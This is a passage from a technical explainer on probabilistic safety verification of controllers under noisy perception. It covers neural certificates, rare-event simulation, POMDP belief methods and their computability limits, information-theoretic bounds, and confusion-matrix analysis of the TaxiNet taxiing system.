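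*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) trains a second neural network as the certificate, to prove that the system reaches a target without entering the unsafe set with probability at least $p$. This network gives each state a non-negative score, which is at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-p)$ in unsafe states. For $p = 0.9$, a run can enter the unsafe set only if its score rises from at most 1 to at least 10. The probability of this is at most 0.1, because the score is non-negative and its expected value never rises. Outside the target, the expected score must also fall by at least some fixed amount per step, so the system cannot run forever without reaching either the target or the unsafe set.

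Training alone doesn't prove that the conditions hold everywhere, because it tests them only at sampled states. A separate program, the verifier, lays a grid over the state space and checks a stricter condition at each grid point. Suppose the expected change in score varies by at most 50 per unit of distance (its *Lipschitz constant*), and every state lies within 0.001 of a grid point. If the expected score falls by more than 0.05 at each grid point, it must fall everywhere in between. To bound the expected score, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into small ranges, finds the highest score the network could give in each range, and weights it by the range's probability. If the check fails at some states, they are added to the training data and the loop repeats.

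The team tested this on a simple two-dimensional system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, and certified probabilities of up to 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4% respectively for controllers that the loop had retrained together with the certificate. In a second experiment, the team kept briefly trained controllers fixed, and certification failed on all three tasks. When the loop could also change the controller, it certified 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. So the method is better at producing a controller it can certify than at certifying one it is given. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same difficulty for continuous-time systems, where deep policies often fail certification and engineers then retrain them repeatedly with little guidance on what to improve.

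Probabilities around 90% are also far too low for a passenger vehicle. Higher ones are difficult to certify because the score has to rise more steeply, and a steep function needs a very fine grid. For 99.9999%, the score must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least a million in the unsafe set. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to output the logarithm of the score instead, which only has to rise to about 14. Together with tighter estimates of the Lipschitz constants, this let them certify 99.9999% on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, in three minutes or less on average. They too let the loop retrain the controller.

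The number of dimensions is a harder limit. A car's position, heading and speed already take up four dimensions, and a grid with 1,000 points along each axis has a million points in two dimensions but a trillion in four. On a four-dimensional task, Badings and colleagues certified probabilities of up to 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten attempts.

In both sets of experiments, the controller receives the true state. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, add sensor noise. Their controller network receives $s + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a random error drawn afresh at each step, while the certificate remains a function of the true state $s$. The condition on the expected score becomes

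$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\left[V\big(f(s, \pi(s+\delta))\big)\right] \le V(s) + c,$$

where $f$ gives the next state. This is the lane calculation again, with a continuous error instead of two possible readings.

The method certifies both upper and lower bounds, so it can also prove that a controller's probability of reaching an unsafe state is at least a certain value. On four standard control tasks, the simulated results lay between the two bounds. The published bounds are averages over 10,000 starting states, so the risk from a particular start may be higher. The paper's noise also has the same distribution in every state, whereas the lane sensor makes mistakes only at the edge. The proof would still hold for noise that varies by state, since it needs only the expected next score from each state, but applying it would require the error distribution for each state.

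### When the dynamics are also learned

These certificates all use equations for how the system moves. If the equations are unknown, an analyst can learn them from data, but the learned model is uncertain. A *Bayesian neural network* represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of a single set of weights.

In *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024) calculate lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal safely under such a model. They divide the state space into cells and work backwards from the final step, as in the exact recursion. At each step, they bound the network's outputs over a whole cell and keep the least favourable result, so the final bound cannot exceed the true probability of success under the model.

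They also design controllers to maximise the lower bound. On their hardest benchmark, these controllers had more than four times as many certifiable states as purely data-driven ones, and more than three times the average guaranteed probability. A guarantee can improve because the controller is safer or because it is easier to analyse, so these ratios do not measure how much safer the controllers are.

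The bounds hold for one particular posterior, and approximating it differently would change them. The model also draws new weights at every step, although a real car has the same brakes and steering throughout a trip. Suppose the data make it equally likely that the car pulls one centimetre to the left at every step or one centimetre to the right at every step. The real car will certainly be ten centimetres off course after ten steps. If the model redraws the direction at each step, the car ends up that far off course only when all ten draws agree, which has a probability of about 0.002. Redrawing the weights can therefore greatly underestimate the risk when failure comes from an error that builds up in one direction.

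### Counting failures in simulation

To estimate the probability by sampling, the analyst runs the controller in a simulator many times and counts the failures. This requires no equations or grid. The number of runs needed for a given precision does not depend on the dimension of the state, so the method suits cars and drones whose state spaces are far too large for certificates.

If the reach probability is $p$, then the probability that none of $n$ independent runs reaches an unsafe state is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound after a test with no failures, which is very nearly $3/n$. Showing that the reach probability is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure, and one in a billion takes about three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

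Such a test rejects many controllers that are good enough. The lane vehicle's three-step reach probability of 0.00975 is just under the limit of 0.01, but the vehicle would complete 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. To pass this test 95% of the time, a vehicle would need a reach probability of about 0.00017, roughly a sixtieth of the limit.

Estimating a small probability takes even more simulations than bounding it. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 1% takes about ten billion simulations (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*).

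### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed by making failures more frequent in the simulator and correcting for the change. In the lane example, the analyst could let the sensor miss the edge half the time instead of one time in ten. A run of two steps then leaves the road with probability $0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. Each of these failures contains one miss, which the simulator made five times more likely, so the analyst counts it as a fifth of a failure. The estimate still averages $0.025/5 = 0.005$, the correct probability, but 1,000 runs now contain about 25 failures instead of five.

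When a controller observes through a camera, the analyst first needs to know how likely each misreading is. Innes and Ramamoorthy use a *perception error model*, a small network that predicts whether the real detector will notice an obstacle. They trained it on the detector's results for 37,498 obstacles in real traffic images. Its inputs are 14 numbers that describe the obstacle's type, position and orientation, and how much of it is hidden, so the simulator does not have to draw realistic pictures.

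The test simulates an emergency stop in which one car follows another at 70 km/h and the car in front brakes. A run counts as a crash if the gap falls below two metres. Ordinary simulation produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The adaptive method instead runs ten batches of 100 simulations, and after each batch it makes the misses from the most dangerous runs more likely. The final 100 runs produced 52 crashes, and the estimated crash probability was $5.0 \times 10^{-15}$. Each estimate took about 1,200 simulations, including preparation, and the researchers averaged ten estimates. If the estimate is right, ordinary sampling would need about 200 trillion runs to produce one crash.

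The estimate is rough, with a standard error of $3.8 \times 10^{-15}$, and no one can check it by brute force. A comparison in the same experiment shows how badly importance sampling can go wrong. When the simulated detector missed half of all obstacles at every distance, 77 of 100 runs crashed, but the estimate was $2.6 \times 10^{-48}$, more than $10^{33}$ times smaller than the first estimate. Its standard error was only about a fifth of its value. The crashes included many misses at long range, which almost never happen with the real detector. The likelier kind of crash, with misses only at close range, hardly appeared in the sample, so the standard error was small even though the estimate was far too low.

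An estimate like $10^{-15}$ also depends on the misses being independent once the 14 inputs are fixed. Dirt on the lens, which the inputs do not describe, would break this assumption, just as lasting fog would. If dirt caused a crash in one run in a billion, the true probability would be about 200,000 times the estimate. Innes and Ramamoorthy note that weather, time of day and reflections affect real detectors but are missing from their model, which also leaves out false alarms.

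### What each method needs from the simulator

| Method | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|
| Exact recursion | Every transition probability of a finite chain |
| Certificate | Equations for the dynamics and controller, limits on how steeply they change, and the distribution of the noise |
| Bayesian neural network bound | A posterior that fits the real dynamics |
| Ordinary sampling | Independent runs that fail as often as the real system does |
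| Rare-event sampling with a perception error model | Correct probabilities for every perception output, and the ability to change them in the simulator |

Ordinary sampling requires the fewest assumptions and is the only method here that can work without a simulator, because the runs can take place on the real machine. The tester then needs to assume only that the runs are independent and that later conditions resemble those of the test. Three million test drives cost far more than three million simulations, but a simulator may be wrong about the failures that matter. The racing drone's simulator, for example, predicted lap times well but crash rates poorly.

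A certificate is a proof about a system's equations, so it may not apply to the real system if the two differ. *VeRecycle* (2025) addresses how to reclaim guarantees from existing certificates after a system changes. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) proposes a statistical test that tracks the scores during operation and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the expected score no longer falls as required. The test limits the probability of a false alarm, but it needs a stream of true states. A vehicle with only noisy readings would have to calculate the scores from estimated states, and perception errors could then hide the change that the test is meant to detect.

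## The best that any controller could do with the same sensor

The lane vehicle leaves the road within 100 steps in 38% of runs, but this number does not tell an engineer what to fix. A better controller might bring it down, or the sensor might be so poor that no controller could. The engineer needs a second number for comparison, the lowest reach probability that any controller could achieve with the same readings:

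$$P^*_{\text{reach}} = \inf_{\pi} P^{\pi}_{\text{reach}}.$$

Here $\pi$ stands for any rule that picks actions from past readings and actions, including rules with unlimited memory and every neural network controller. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest value that controllers can attain or approach. If a controller's reach probability is close to $P^*_{\text{reach}}$, more training can barely lower it, and only a better sensor, a different machine or an easier task will help.

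For the lane example, we now need to know what happens if the vehicle steers back when it is already at the centre. The earlier calculations did not need this because the controller never steers back there. Let $x$ be the probability that this needless correction takes the vehicle off the road, and assume that the vehicle otherwise stays at the centre.

| $x$ | Present controller, 100 steps | A better controller with the same sensor |
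|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | Steer back at every step: 0 |
| 0.008 | 0.38 | Hold course and steer back in turn: about 0.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.38 | None exists |

If needless corrections are harmless, every failure is due to the controller, since it could ignore its sensor, steer back at every step and never leave the road. At $x = 0.008$, steering back at every step is too risky, but alternating between holding course and steering back works better than the present rule. Holding course from the centre cannot take the vehicle off the road in that step, and steering back in the next step undoes any drift. At $x = 0.02$, no controller with the same sensor could do better than the present one. The 38% is then due to the sensor, because with a perfect one the same vehicle would never leave the road.

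All three vehicles behave identically under the present controller, so no amount of testing that controller would show an engineer which vehicle is on the test track.

### What the controller has to remember

The best controller may need memory. The belief summarises everything that can be inferred about the present state from the past, but storing it is not always enough for safety. If a system can enter the unsafe set and leave it again, the controller must also track the probability that the run has already failed.

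*Optimal Control of Partially Observable Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, by Ding, Abate and Tomlin, gives a small example in which a robot moves along a row of four positions, $q_1$ to $q_4$, and only the middle two are safe. Each action moves the robot one position left or right, but a move past either end leaves it where it is. The sensor reports which half of the row the robot is in and is right with probability 0.9. The robot starts at $q_2$ or $q_3$ with equal probability. The only safe first move is right from $q_2$ and left from $q_3$, so a robot that follows the sensor's first reading makes a safe move with probability 0.9. After that, it can stay safe indefinitely by moving back and forth between $q_2$ and $q_3$.

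Now take 1,000 runs in which the first report is "left" and the robot moves right and then left again. In 900 of them it started at $q_2$, visited $q_3$ and is back at $q_2$, safe all along. In the other 100 it started at $q_3$, went to $q_4$ and is back at $q_3$, so the run has already failed. The sensor now reports "right". The robot makes the same two moves again, and on its return the sensor reports "right" once more. Two such reports are both false in 9 of the 900 safe runs and both true in 81 of the 100 failed ones. (The readings in between carry no information, because $q_3$ and $q_4$ are in the same half.)

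The ordinary belief therefore puts the robot at $q_3$ with probability 0.9, which favors moving left. But the 81 runs at $q_3$ can no longer be saved, and moving left would cause the 9 runs that are still safe to fail.

Ding and colleagues fix this by tracking the joint distribution of the state and a "safe so far" flag. In the example, the robot has been safe so far and is at $q_2$ with probability 0.1, and has been safe so far and is at $q_3$ with probability 0, so it should move right. They prove that an optimal controller needs only this joint distribution. If the robot starts in the safe positions with probability $\beta$ and the sensor is right with probability $\alpha$, the highest achievable probability of staying safe is $\alpha\beta$ for every horizon of at least one step. The flag doubles the number of states in a finite model.

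Lesser and Oishi get to the same place without adding the flag to the state. They keep the product of indicators from the definition of the reach probability and derive an update for a modified belief $\sigma$. For finitely many states, and apart from a scaling factor, it is

$$\sigma'(s') = O(o \mid s') \sum_{s \in A} T(s' \mid s, a)\, \sigma(s).$$

This is the Bayes update, except that the sum runs only over the safe states $A$, so a run that enters the unsafe set drops out at the next step and cannot return. Lesser and Oishi find that $\sigma$ agrees with the distribution of Ding and colleagues, apart from scaling and a reweighting of the readings that should make them easier to sample. They think the flag's only advantage is that it turns the problem into a familiar form.

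A common shortcut is to design an estimator first and then a controller that treats its estimate as the true state. This approach is not guaranteed to be optimal for safety. For example, when the lane vehicle with $x = 0.008$ receives a report of "centre", the best single estimate is that it is at the centre, where steering back brings only risk. Yet a controller that steers back on every second step is safer than one that treats the report as true.

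### Planning over beliefs

When the belief, with the flag where necessary, contains everything the controller needs, the hidden-state problem can be treated as a fully observed one whose states are beliefs. After an action, each possible reading leads to a new belief, with the probability of that reading. This model is called the *belief MDP*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the controller sees the state. The best value in the belief MDP equals the best value in the original problem. A controller that knows its current belief needs no other memory unless there is a horizon, in which case it also needs to know how many steps remain.

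The difficulty is that even the three-state lane example has infinitely many beliefs. Suppose the vehicle starts at the centre, holds course and keeps receiving the report "centre". Given that it is still on the road, the probability that it is at the edge is 0.01099 after one report, 0.01159 after two and 0.01163 after three. This probability converges quickly but never repeats a value.

Bork, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs*, deal with this by computing with a finite set of beliefs. They ask the opposite question, how likely the worst possible controller is to reach a bad state, which fits cases where the controller is an intruder searching for a hidden secret. Their running example has nine states and five distinguishable observations. A controller that saw the state could reach the bad state with certainty. If it reacts only to the current observation,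 the highest probability it can achieve is 37/64, or about 0.58. Choosing a different first action and then reacting in this way raises the probability to about 0.64. Some controller that sees only the observations achieves 0.65, but none achieves 0.7.

Finding a controller that achieves 0.65 proves that 0.65 is possible, but ruling out 0.7 is harder because the proof has to cover every controller, whatever its memory. Bork and colleagues replace each belief outside a finite set with a mixture of neighbouring beliefs inside it. In effect, the controller learns which of the neighbours applies. This extra information can't hurt, so the controller can do at least as well in the simplified model as in the real one. The simplified model therefore gives an upper bound on the best probability when the aim is to reach a set of states, and a lower bound on $P^*_{\text{reach}}$ when the aim is to avoid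 them. An engineer needs the lower bound to show that no controller could do better.

After the first reading, the four-position robot believes it is in one middle position with probability 0.9 and in the other with probability 0.1, and it will fail with probability at least 0.1. If the finite set contains only the two beliefs that are certain, the 0.9/0.1 belief is a mixture of these two. Each has a failure probability of 0, so the lower bound is 0, which is correct but useless because it is also the answer for a perfect sensor. Adding the fifty-fifty belief, from which the robot fails with probability 0.5, gives a better bound. The 0.9/0.1 belief is then a mixture of certainty about the likelier position, with weight 0.8, and the fifty-fifty belief, with weight 0.2. The bound rises to $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, which is exact.

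In larger problems, the procedure adds beliefs to the set step by step, where the approximation is coarsest. It can also stop exploring at some beliefs and assume that the controller sees the state from then on, which again gives a lower bound on the minimum probability of reaching an unsafe state. Any concrete controller gives an upper bound, because its probability of reaching an unsafe state cannot be below that minimum.

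Bork and colleagues built the method into Storm, a *model checker*, which is a program that computes such probabilities automatically. On a planning benchmark called Refuel, with 208 states, the best success probability is 0.98 if the controller sees the state and 0.67 if it sees only the observations. The difference of 0.31 is due to poor observation, and no training could remove it. For a version with 470 states, the computation ran out of memory after narrowing the best probability to between 0.45 and 0.58, compared with 0.99 for a controller that sees the state. Both versions are far smaller than a grid for a car, which has millions of states.

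Continuous states make the problem harder because each belief is then a function over a continuous space. Even the usual normal distribution does not stay normal after the safety update, which cuts off everything outside the safe set. In their work on approximate verification, Lesser and Oishi replace the safe region with a grid. For systems with linear motion in each mode and normally distributed noise, they show that the resulting error in the best safety probability is at most proportional to the size of the cells and the number of steps. Systems in operation mostly track a sample of possible states instead of the exact belief. If the sensor's error rates are themselves uncertain, a set of beliefs has to replace the single one.

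### What no algorithm can compute

For a finite model with a finite horizon, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state can be computed, because a finite tree contains every possible sequence of actions and readings, but the computation is hard. Fijalkow and colleagues recall that deciding whether some controller achieves a given total reward within the horizon is PSPACE-complete, and Ding and colleagues note the same difficulty for their version of the safety problem. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and every known algorithm for them takes exponential time in the worst case.

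Without a horizon, what can be computed depends greatly on whether the aim is to reach a set or to avoid one. For reaching, Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2003 result by Madani, Hanks and Condon that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target even to within 1/3. Even if this probability is sure to be either above 2/3 or below 1/3, it is undecidable which, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

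The work of Madani and colleagues rules out more. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm can always tell a best probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ from one of at most $\varepsilon$. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an error below 1/2, so none has a better worst-case guarantee than a program that prints 0.5 for every problem, which is never off by more than 1/2.

Avoiding an unsafe set means minimising the reach probability, and here the answer is different. Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2025), in *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, prove that an algorithm can approximate the lowest reach probability to any desired precision in every finite POMDP. It works in three steps:

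- Find every set of states from which a controller can avoid failure with certainty, even if it knows only that the state is somewhere in the set. There are finitely many such sets.
- Explore the beliefs forward from the start.
- Stop a branch, and count it as safe, when its belief gives one of these sets a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

From a belief where the search stops, a suitable controller fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so stopping there adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the error. The search ends because at every other belief, any controller has at least some fixed positive probability of failing within a fixed number of steps. A run therefore soon either fails or reaches a belief where the search stops. When the aim is to reach a target, there is no such guarantee, and a controller may gather information indefinitely while it could still either succeed or fail.

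Without the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the search might never stop. Bertrand and colleagues give an example in which the controller keeps receiving the same signal, and its belief that it is in a permanently safe state rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.93 but never reaches 1. With $\varepsilon = 1/8$, the search stops at 0.93.

The proof gives little information about running time, because the "fixed probability of failure" that it guarantees shrinks extremely fast as the number of states grows. For a three-state model like the lane vehicle and a tolerance of 0.01, this probability is about $2 \times 10^{-40}$ over 16 steps. Real problems may behave far better, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

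Comparing the lowest reach probability with an exact threshold, such as 0.01, remains undecidable, but only because the two might be equal. If they differ, a fine enough approximation shows which is larger. Engineers do not need to distinguish a risk of exactly 0.01 from one that differs from it only in the twentieth decimal place.

A vehicle that must reach a target as well as stay safe faces a reach-avoid problem. Without a horizon, solving it means finding the highest probability of reaching the target, so the impossibility result again applies in full.

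### Models where the problem gets easier

The impossibility result applies to POMDPs in general, so researchers have looked for smaller classes that escape it. In *Revealing POMDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) study models in which, each time the system enters a state, there is a positive probability that the controller receives a signal identifying that state with certainty. The controller therefore knows the exact state from time to time, which keeps its uncertainty from building up indefinitely. For these models, an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the highest probability of reaching a target. The result also gives a time bound for the avoidance problem.

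Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) show that approximation is also possible for *posterior-deterministic* models, in which the current state, the action and the reading determine the next state. Once a controller has identified the state, it can track it exactly from then on. One example is a machine that observes its own position but not which of several possible environments it is in, such as a dry road or an icy one, provided the environment never changes.

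The four-position robot belongs to this second class, since its moves are deterministic and only its readings are noisy. The lane vehicle belongs to neither class. If it holds course at the centre and the sensor then reports "centre", it may be at the centre or at the edge, so the next state is not determined. Also, no reading guarantees that the vehicle is at the centre. An occasional satellite fix that gave the exact position would make the model revealing, however rare the fixes were. It might not make the vehicle much safer, because these classes describe how hard the calculation is, not how good the sensor is.

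Another way forward is to give up on finding the optimum and look for a controller that is provably good enough. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, combine a planner that offers no guarantees with a model checker that does:

- The planner, DESPOT, samples possible futures and suggests an action for any given history of readings.
- A learning procedure generalises from these suggestions to a controller with a finite number of memory settings.
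- Storm calculates the exact safety of that controller, on the Markov chain that combines it with the system.
- If the controller is not safe enough, Storm returns runs that end in failure. The procedure looks for a point where the controller departs from the planner's advice, corrects it there and starts again.

In the paper's introductory example, a robot on a 4-by-3 grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1, leaving it in place. A controller with four memory settings has it move right three times and then step up and down between two cells of different colours. The first three moves all succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If they do, the robot can then work out its position from the colours and stay safe forever.

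The guarantee comes entirely from the last calculation, so a bad planner can slow the loop but cannot produce a false certificate. The loop is sure to finish if the planner's advice is itself safe enough and amounts to a rule with finite memory. If the loop keeps running without success, a better controller may still exist. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their prototype solved problems that are difficult for existing formal tools, and they recommend it as one method among several.

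They also argue that if some controller stays safe with a probability above a threshold, then so does one with finite memory. Their proof relies on the claim that a run that stays safe forever must eventually reach a belief from which safety is certain. The example of Bertrand and colleagues contradicts this claim, since the belief there approaches certainty but never reaches it. The conclusion still holds, because a controller can follow a finite plan until safety is nearly certain and then switch to a fixed rule. The small loss in probability does not matter if the original controller exceeds the threshold by any margin.

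### Limits from information theory

Belief calculations give precise answers for small models. For larger models, the amount of information in the sensor readings can sometimes be used to bound how well any controller can do, without computing over beliefs.

In the simplest case, the four-position robot, two equally likely states need opposite moves and the sensor is right 90% of the time, so every controller fails in at least 10% of runs. Deriving this limit from information alone starts with the *mutual information* $I$, the average amount by which a reading reduces uncertainty about the state. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit before the reading, as for a fair coin, and about 0.47 bits afterwards, so $I$ is about 0.53 bits.

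Now imagine that someone shuffles the readings, so that each robot receives one from a different run. The readings are then worthless, and no controller succeeds more often than the best blind one, whose success probability $r$ is 0.5. The mutual information measures exactly how far the real situation differs, statistically, from the shuffled one. Turning readings into actions, and actions into success or failure, cannot increase that difference. The success probability $p$ of any controller that does better than the blind one therefore has to satisfy

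$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{r} + (1-p) \log_2 \frac{1-p}{1-r} \le I.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $I = 0.53$, the largest $p$ that fits is 0.9, which is correct. The argument doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it applies equally to a lookup table and a network with billions of weights.

*Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2023) develops bounds of this kind for robots. The bound is easier to derive for a single decision than for several steps, where the robot's actions affect what it sees later. The paper handles the longer case by working backwards from the final step. Its examples include a robot avoiding lava and one steering around obstacles with a noisy depth sensor. It also compares the limits with the performance of actual controllers, which matters because a limit may be far better than any controller can achieve.

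The inequality is already loose when the four-position robot can take three independent readings before its first move. Its best strategy is to follow the majority, which is wrong 2.8% of the time. The three readings together supply about 0.86 bits, and from this the inequality gives a lower bound of only 1.9% on any controller's failure rate. The bound is correct, but an engineer who took it as the target would keep looking for a controller that does not exist. If the same patch of fog spoils all three readings in the same way, they carry no more information than one, and the lowest achievable failure rate is again 10%.

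Irrelevant information can make the bound useless. For example, the sensor might also report, without error, whether the sky is clear, and the modeller might include the sky in the state. If clear and cloudy skies are equally likely, $I$ rises by one bit, and the inequality no longer rules out a success probability of 1, although the robot is no safer than before. Counting only information about the parts of the state that affect the outcome avoids this problem.

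All of these limits, whether based on beliefs or on information, also depend on what the modeller counts as the reading. If the reading is the output of a perception network, "centre" or "edge", the limit applies to every controller that acts on this output. Controllers that use the camera image directly may do better, because the image may contain information that the network discards. When a controller is close to the limit, there is little to gain from a better steering rule, but retraining the perception network may still be worthwhile.

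## Replacing the camera and the network by a table of error rates

A single error rate describes the lane vehicle's sensor. An analyst can estimate such rates for a camera and a neural network by counting how often the network's output, such as "left of the centre line", is wrong on labelled test images.

The counts form a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true state and a column for each output. Developers of image classifiers routinely make these tables. Dividing each count by its row total estimates the probability of each output in each state, which an observation model must specify.

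Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, turned a table of error rates into a Markov chain for a car that must stop if a pedestrian is standing on the pavement ahead. In their example, a network shown a pedestrian 15 times reports a pedestrian 10 times, some other object twice, and an empty pavement three times. The car slows down for a pedestrian or an object and speeds up for an empty pavement. A car that starts at its top speed of 10 has just enough room to stop if it slows at every step. To stop, it needs nine reports of "pedestrian" or "object" in a row, followed by a report of "pedestrian". The probability of this is $(12/15)^9 \times 10/15$, or about 0.09, which is much lower than the network's 10/15 probability of recognising a pedestrian in a single observation.

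### The taxiing aircraft

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A simple controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right.

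The unsafe set has two parts. The aircraft must not be more than 8 metres from the centre line, which would put it off the taxiway, and it must not turn more than 35 degrees away from the line, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back. The team divided the safe distances into five cells (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the safe headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from their industry partner and counted its outputs. The results for heading were:

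| True heading | Images | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A second table covers position. When the aircraft is on the centre line, for example, TaxiNet outputs "centre" with probability 0.842, "right" with probability 0.148 and "left" with probability 0.01. Over all images, it picks the correct cell 62% of the time for position and 70% for heading.

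These frequencies replace $O(o \mid s)$ in the formula that combines sensor, controller and dynamics into one chain. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of each kind of failure. The calculation is fast because the size of the tables depends on the number of cells, not on the size of the network. With the horizon set to 30, it took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

### Two decisions by hand

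In the published code, the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. If it turns right by mistake, it moves one cell to the right and now heads right. If it turns right again, it exceeds 35 degrees and the run fails.

The controller makes the first wrong turn if TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is centred but heading left, which has probability $0.842 \times 0.304 = 0.2560$. It also does so if TaxiNet reports that the aircraft is left of the line and heading straight or left, which adds $0.01 \times 0.979 = 0.0098$, for a total of 0.2658.

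The aircraft is now right of the line and heading right. In this position, TaxiNet reports "centre" with probability 0.339 and a left-hand heading with probability 0.107, and the two together make the controller turn right again. The product is 0.0363, and some rarer combinations raise it to 0.0368. The probability of a heading failure within two decisions is therefore

$$0.2658 \times 0.0368 \approx 0.0098.$$

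Two wrong left turns in a row add only about 0.000005 to the probability of reaching an unsafe state. TaxiNet recognises a left-hand heading 95.7% of the time, so the controller nearly always corrects a mistaken left turn. It recognises a right-hand heading barely half the time. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference.

The calculation also shows which misreadings matter most. TaxiNet read a right-hand heading as straight in 744 images and as left in 211. Correcting the 744 would raise its heading accuracy by almost seven percentage points but lower the two-decision figure by only 1%. Correcting the 211 would raise accuracy by less than two points but lower the figure from 0.0098 to about 0.0001.

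The 744 images matter more for the other kind of failure, leaving the taxiway. This takes at least three decisions, and the same tables give a probability of 0.0091 that the aircraft leaves within three. Correcting the 744 images would cut this to about 0.0016, and correcting the 211 would cut it to about 0.0031. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss both effects.

These numbers are not accident rates for a real aircraft. The model has 15 safe states, its steps have no specified duration, and a single wrong decision moves the aircraft into the next cell. A real aircraft might receive many more images before drifting that far.

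### A guard that rejects images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which rejects images that TaxiNet is likely to misread. They ran TaxiNet on 5,554 separate images and looked for patterns in its internal values that appeared only when it was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern covered 755 images. The system discards any new image that fits one of the selected patterns and takes another, but gives up after ten rejections in a row.

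Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% pass the guard. TaxiNet's heading accuracy on those images is 76%, and the rate at which it reads a right-hand heading as left falls from 0.107 to 0.048. With the new tables, the probability of a heading failure within two decisions falls from 0.0098 to 0.0043, and the probability of leaving the taxiway within three decisions falls from 0.0091 to 0.0040.

In the model, the guard almost never makes the system give up, because ten rejections in a row have probability $0.179^{10}$, about three in 100 million, if every new image is an independent draw. But pictures taken moments apart show nearly the same scene. If a low sun triggers the guard once, it may well trigger it ten times in a row, and the system would then give up much more often than the model predicts.

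### How exact are the rates?

The frequencies are uncertain because they are estimated from a finite number of images. The team used a tool called FACT to turn this uncertainty into confidence intervals for the failure probability. FACT expresses the failure probability as a formula in the unknown error rates, then searches for the lowest and highest values the formula can take while the rates stay within their confidence intervals.

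The formula grows quickly with the horizon. Within a two-hour limit, FACT could not get beyond a horizon setting of 4, which allows three decisions. It reached 4 only because the team left out misreadings that never occurred in the data.

For short horizons, though, sampling error is a fairly small problem. The rate of 0.107 comes from 1,972 images, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.093 to 0.121. Using either end of that interval changes the two-decision figure by about an eighth, much less than some of the model's assumptions can change it.

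### Five assumptions behind the number

The analysis assumes that the distribution of images stays fixed, which is a strong assumption for an outdoor camera. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones, and it uses a separate table for each condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a table from one environment still fits another.

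The test images in each row of the table must also be representative of those the camera will capture in that state. If most of the images with right-hand headings came from one stretch of taxiway, the rate of 0.107 would mainly reflect errors on that stretch. The set can contain more straight headings than right-hand ones, because each row's rates are calculated from that row's total.

The replacement requires errors at different steps to be independent given the states. The aircraft in the example fails because TaxiNet makes two mistakes in a row, and one reflection on wet ground could cause both. In the extreme case, where TaxiNet repeats its first output at the second decision, the aircraft turns too far in 39% of runs instead of 1%.

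The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent of each other, which Păsăreanu and colleagues describe as a simplification, so the calculation could multiply 0.339 by 0.107. But both errors come from the same image, so they may not be independent. If TaxiNet placed the aircraft at the centre in every image where it misread a right-hand heading as left, the joint probability would be 0.107 and the two-decision figure about 0.028. If the two errors never occurred together, the two-decision figure would be close to zero. A single table for position and heading together would avoid this assumption, but it would have 15 rows with fewer images in each.

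Finally, the table has only one error rate per cell. The five position cells cover 16 metres, so each is more than 3 metres wide on average, and TaxiNet may be much more accurate at one side of a cell than at the other. The average rate is right only if the aircraft's positions within the cell are distributed in the same way as those in the test images. A controller that keeps pushing the aircraft towards one edge of a cell would break this assumption even if every image was typical.

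### Error rates that vary within a cell

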